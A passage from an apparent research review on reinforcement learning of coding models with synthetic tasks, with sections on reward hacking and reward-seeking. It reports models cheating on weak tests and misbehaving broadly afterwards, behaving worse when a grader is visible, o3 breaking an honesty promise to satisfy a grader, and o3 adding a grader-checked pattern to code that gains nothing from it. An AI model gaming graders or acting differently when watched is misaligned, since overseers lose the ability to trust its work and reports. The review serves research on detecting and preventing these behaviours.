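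A developer can distinguish a skill from knowledge of the proposer's habits by testing the model on tasks from another source, which is the purpose of BugSourceBench. New tasks from the same proposer can't reveal the difference because they reflect the same habits. To detect a model that has learned to satisfy graders, a developer has to change the grader or what the model believes about it.

There is good evidence that models learn skills from synthetic tasks. CodeMidas has its solver build features, but the solver's scores also rose on benchmarks that include repairs. Models also learned more about repairing bugs from SWE-Playground's recordings of mixed tasks than from its repair recordings alone.

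Skills don't always carry over, though. When Choi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their model to write functions, its score at writing them rose from 21.7% to 31.8%, but its average at repairing them fell from 25.8% to about 24%. The two abilities are also surprisingly separate in stronger models. Claude Sonnet could write a correct program from scratch for 41.0% of the human-edited bugs it failed to repair. The results may differ from CodeMidas's because a model building a feature in a real project spends much of its time reading, running and correcting code, whereas Choi and colleagues' model wrote a function in a single reply.

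Comparisons between sets of tasks are often hard to interpret because other things changed as well:

| Comparison | What differed besides the kind of task |
|---|---|
| SWE-smith's ways of making bugs | little; same learner, teacher and number of recordings |
| Arctic-SWE's original and strengthened tests | nothing by design; same tasks, model and recipe |
| Choi and colleagues' reference pools | nothing reported |
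| Plain and anchored self-play | the anchored solver also trained on reference bugs |
| Self-play SWE-RL and human issues | probably the number of different tasks per project |
| SWE-Playground and older collections | the number, length and mix of recordings |
| FrogNano and Arctic-SWE | recipe, harness and number of attempts |
| CodeMidas before and after training | no other kind of task to compare with |

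The first three rows are the best evidence that the choice of tasks or tests matters. But the SWE-smith comparison used fine-tuning, and the reference pools affected only short functions. Of the three, only the Arctic-SWE comparison used reinforcement learning on whole projects, and it varied the tests rather than the kind of task.

### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit weak tests may also change in ways unrelated to programming. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them by reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating was possible. As the models learned to cheat, they also became more likely to behave badly on quite different prompts.

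In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) interpret this as the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt gives the model permission to cheat. Cheating then no longer goes against the developer's request, so training is less likely to teach the model to ignore the developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues point out that this can still generalise badly.

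A later Anthropic study found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks. Outside those tasks, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do things it otherwise refused if the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

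These studies differ in their models, training and tests, so they don't show why cheating spreads in some cases and not in others. The stated purpose of a task may be part of the reason. In an earlier experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class. Both cases used the same kind of code, so a task's description can affect what a model learns from it even if the tests and the correct answer stay the same.

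### Measuring whether a model works for the grader

Reward hacking is a behaviour, such as hard-coding an expected answer. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, study reward-seeking, which concerns what a model's behaviour depends on. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

A model that has learned a trick by rote can hack without seeking reward in this sense. When a grader rewards only correct solutions, a reward-seeking model writes correct solutions instead of hacking, and test results can't distinguish it from a model whose goal is to do what the user requested.

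Højmark and colleagues separate the two by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents that instil opposite beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. For example, one set of documents implies that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other set implies the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. If each copy follows the preference its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking. Putting the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

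They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents instead set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the result changed comparatively little during training. This control makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

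In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The 87% is close to how often the later version broke the promise before reading any documents, so in this case the documents didn't make it less honest. It became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

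Some of o3's reasoning showed the same thing openly. In one case, o3 found a grading file in its workspace that checked for a particular way of splitting text, and it added that pattern to code where it served no purpose.

Training on tasks that reward cheating makes a model's behaviour shift further towards the grader's supposed preference when the documents are changed. The average shift was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

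The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises but doesn't overturn it.

Released models now cheat less often than such results might suggest. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models exceeded 10%. A low rate doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a model that recognises a test of its honesty may behave well to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues observed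 this in GPT-5.5, which treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

### Whether varied tasks encourage reward-seeking

The usual advice is to train on as many kinds of task as possible. Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed 18 people in the industry, warns that without diverse, high-quality tasks, much of the computing power used for reinforcement learning could be wasted. The coding experiments mostly support this advice. Self-play SWE-RL worked best when it used a mix of methods to create bugs, and training on 23 familiar projects worked no better than training on a larger number of unrelated ones.

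Recent theory suggests that variety could have a cost. It starts from the observation that training can spread a trait that the reward never measures. The Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution, describes how:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + E[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an attempt shows a trait, $\bar{z}$ is its average, and $w$ is how much more or less likely an update makes that attempt, scaled to average 1. The first term is the effect of favouring some attempts over others. The second term is any change in the trait within the same attempt.

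Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and the model reasons about the grader in three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones. If an update makes each passing attempt 10% more likely and each failing one 10% less likely, the share of attempts with this reasoning rises from 50% to (3 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.9)/8, or 52.5%, even though the tests check only the code.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on internal features of a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The experimenters measured the features at one layer and trained only later layers, which made the second term zero. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately accounted for how the features spread or declined.

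Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

The concern about variety comes from *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, which hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

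Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts, divided evenly among the environments. With ten environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts to practice a trick that works in only one of them, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 100. It can practice a strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader checks, in all 100,000 attempts either way. More variety could therefore weaken tricks that work in only one environment without weakening the general strategy.

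The strategy's starting frequency also matters, as Redwood Research emphasises in its own account of how training selects behaviour. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

The same argument also favours honest general skills. Reading code carefully and testing boundary cases are useful in all 1,000 environments too. Working out what the grader rewards brings more reward than doing the task well only where the tests don't match the task. The Arctic-SWE audit judged that 30% of validated tasks reward a plausible wrong fix, and a reward-seeking model has an advantage on tasks like those. Adding thousands of varied tasks is therefore riskier when their tests are weak. Strong tests remove the advantage, but they don't remove reward-seeking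 that a model has already learned, because a reward-seeking model passes them too.

Good traits can spread in a similar way. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on honesty, fairness and similar traits to its usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on reward-hacking tests, which suggests the effect of variety depends partly on what the added tasks reward.

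The prediction about variety still needs a direct test on coding tasks. Apollo Research has verified its framework on several training pipelines, but the framework could be right about how traits change and still not tell us what a more varied set of programming tasks would do. The o3 experiment doesn't answer this either, because its versions differ in how much training they had, not how varied it was. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same recipe, number of attempts and quality of tests, one on a few coding environments and the other on many, and then measure both with Højmark and colleagues' method. It would also need a benchmark of real repairs to measure how much skill the extra variety added.
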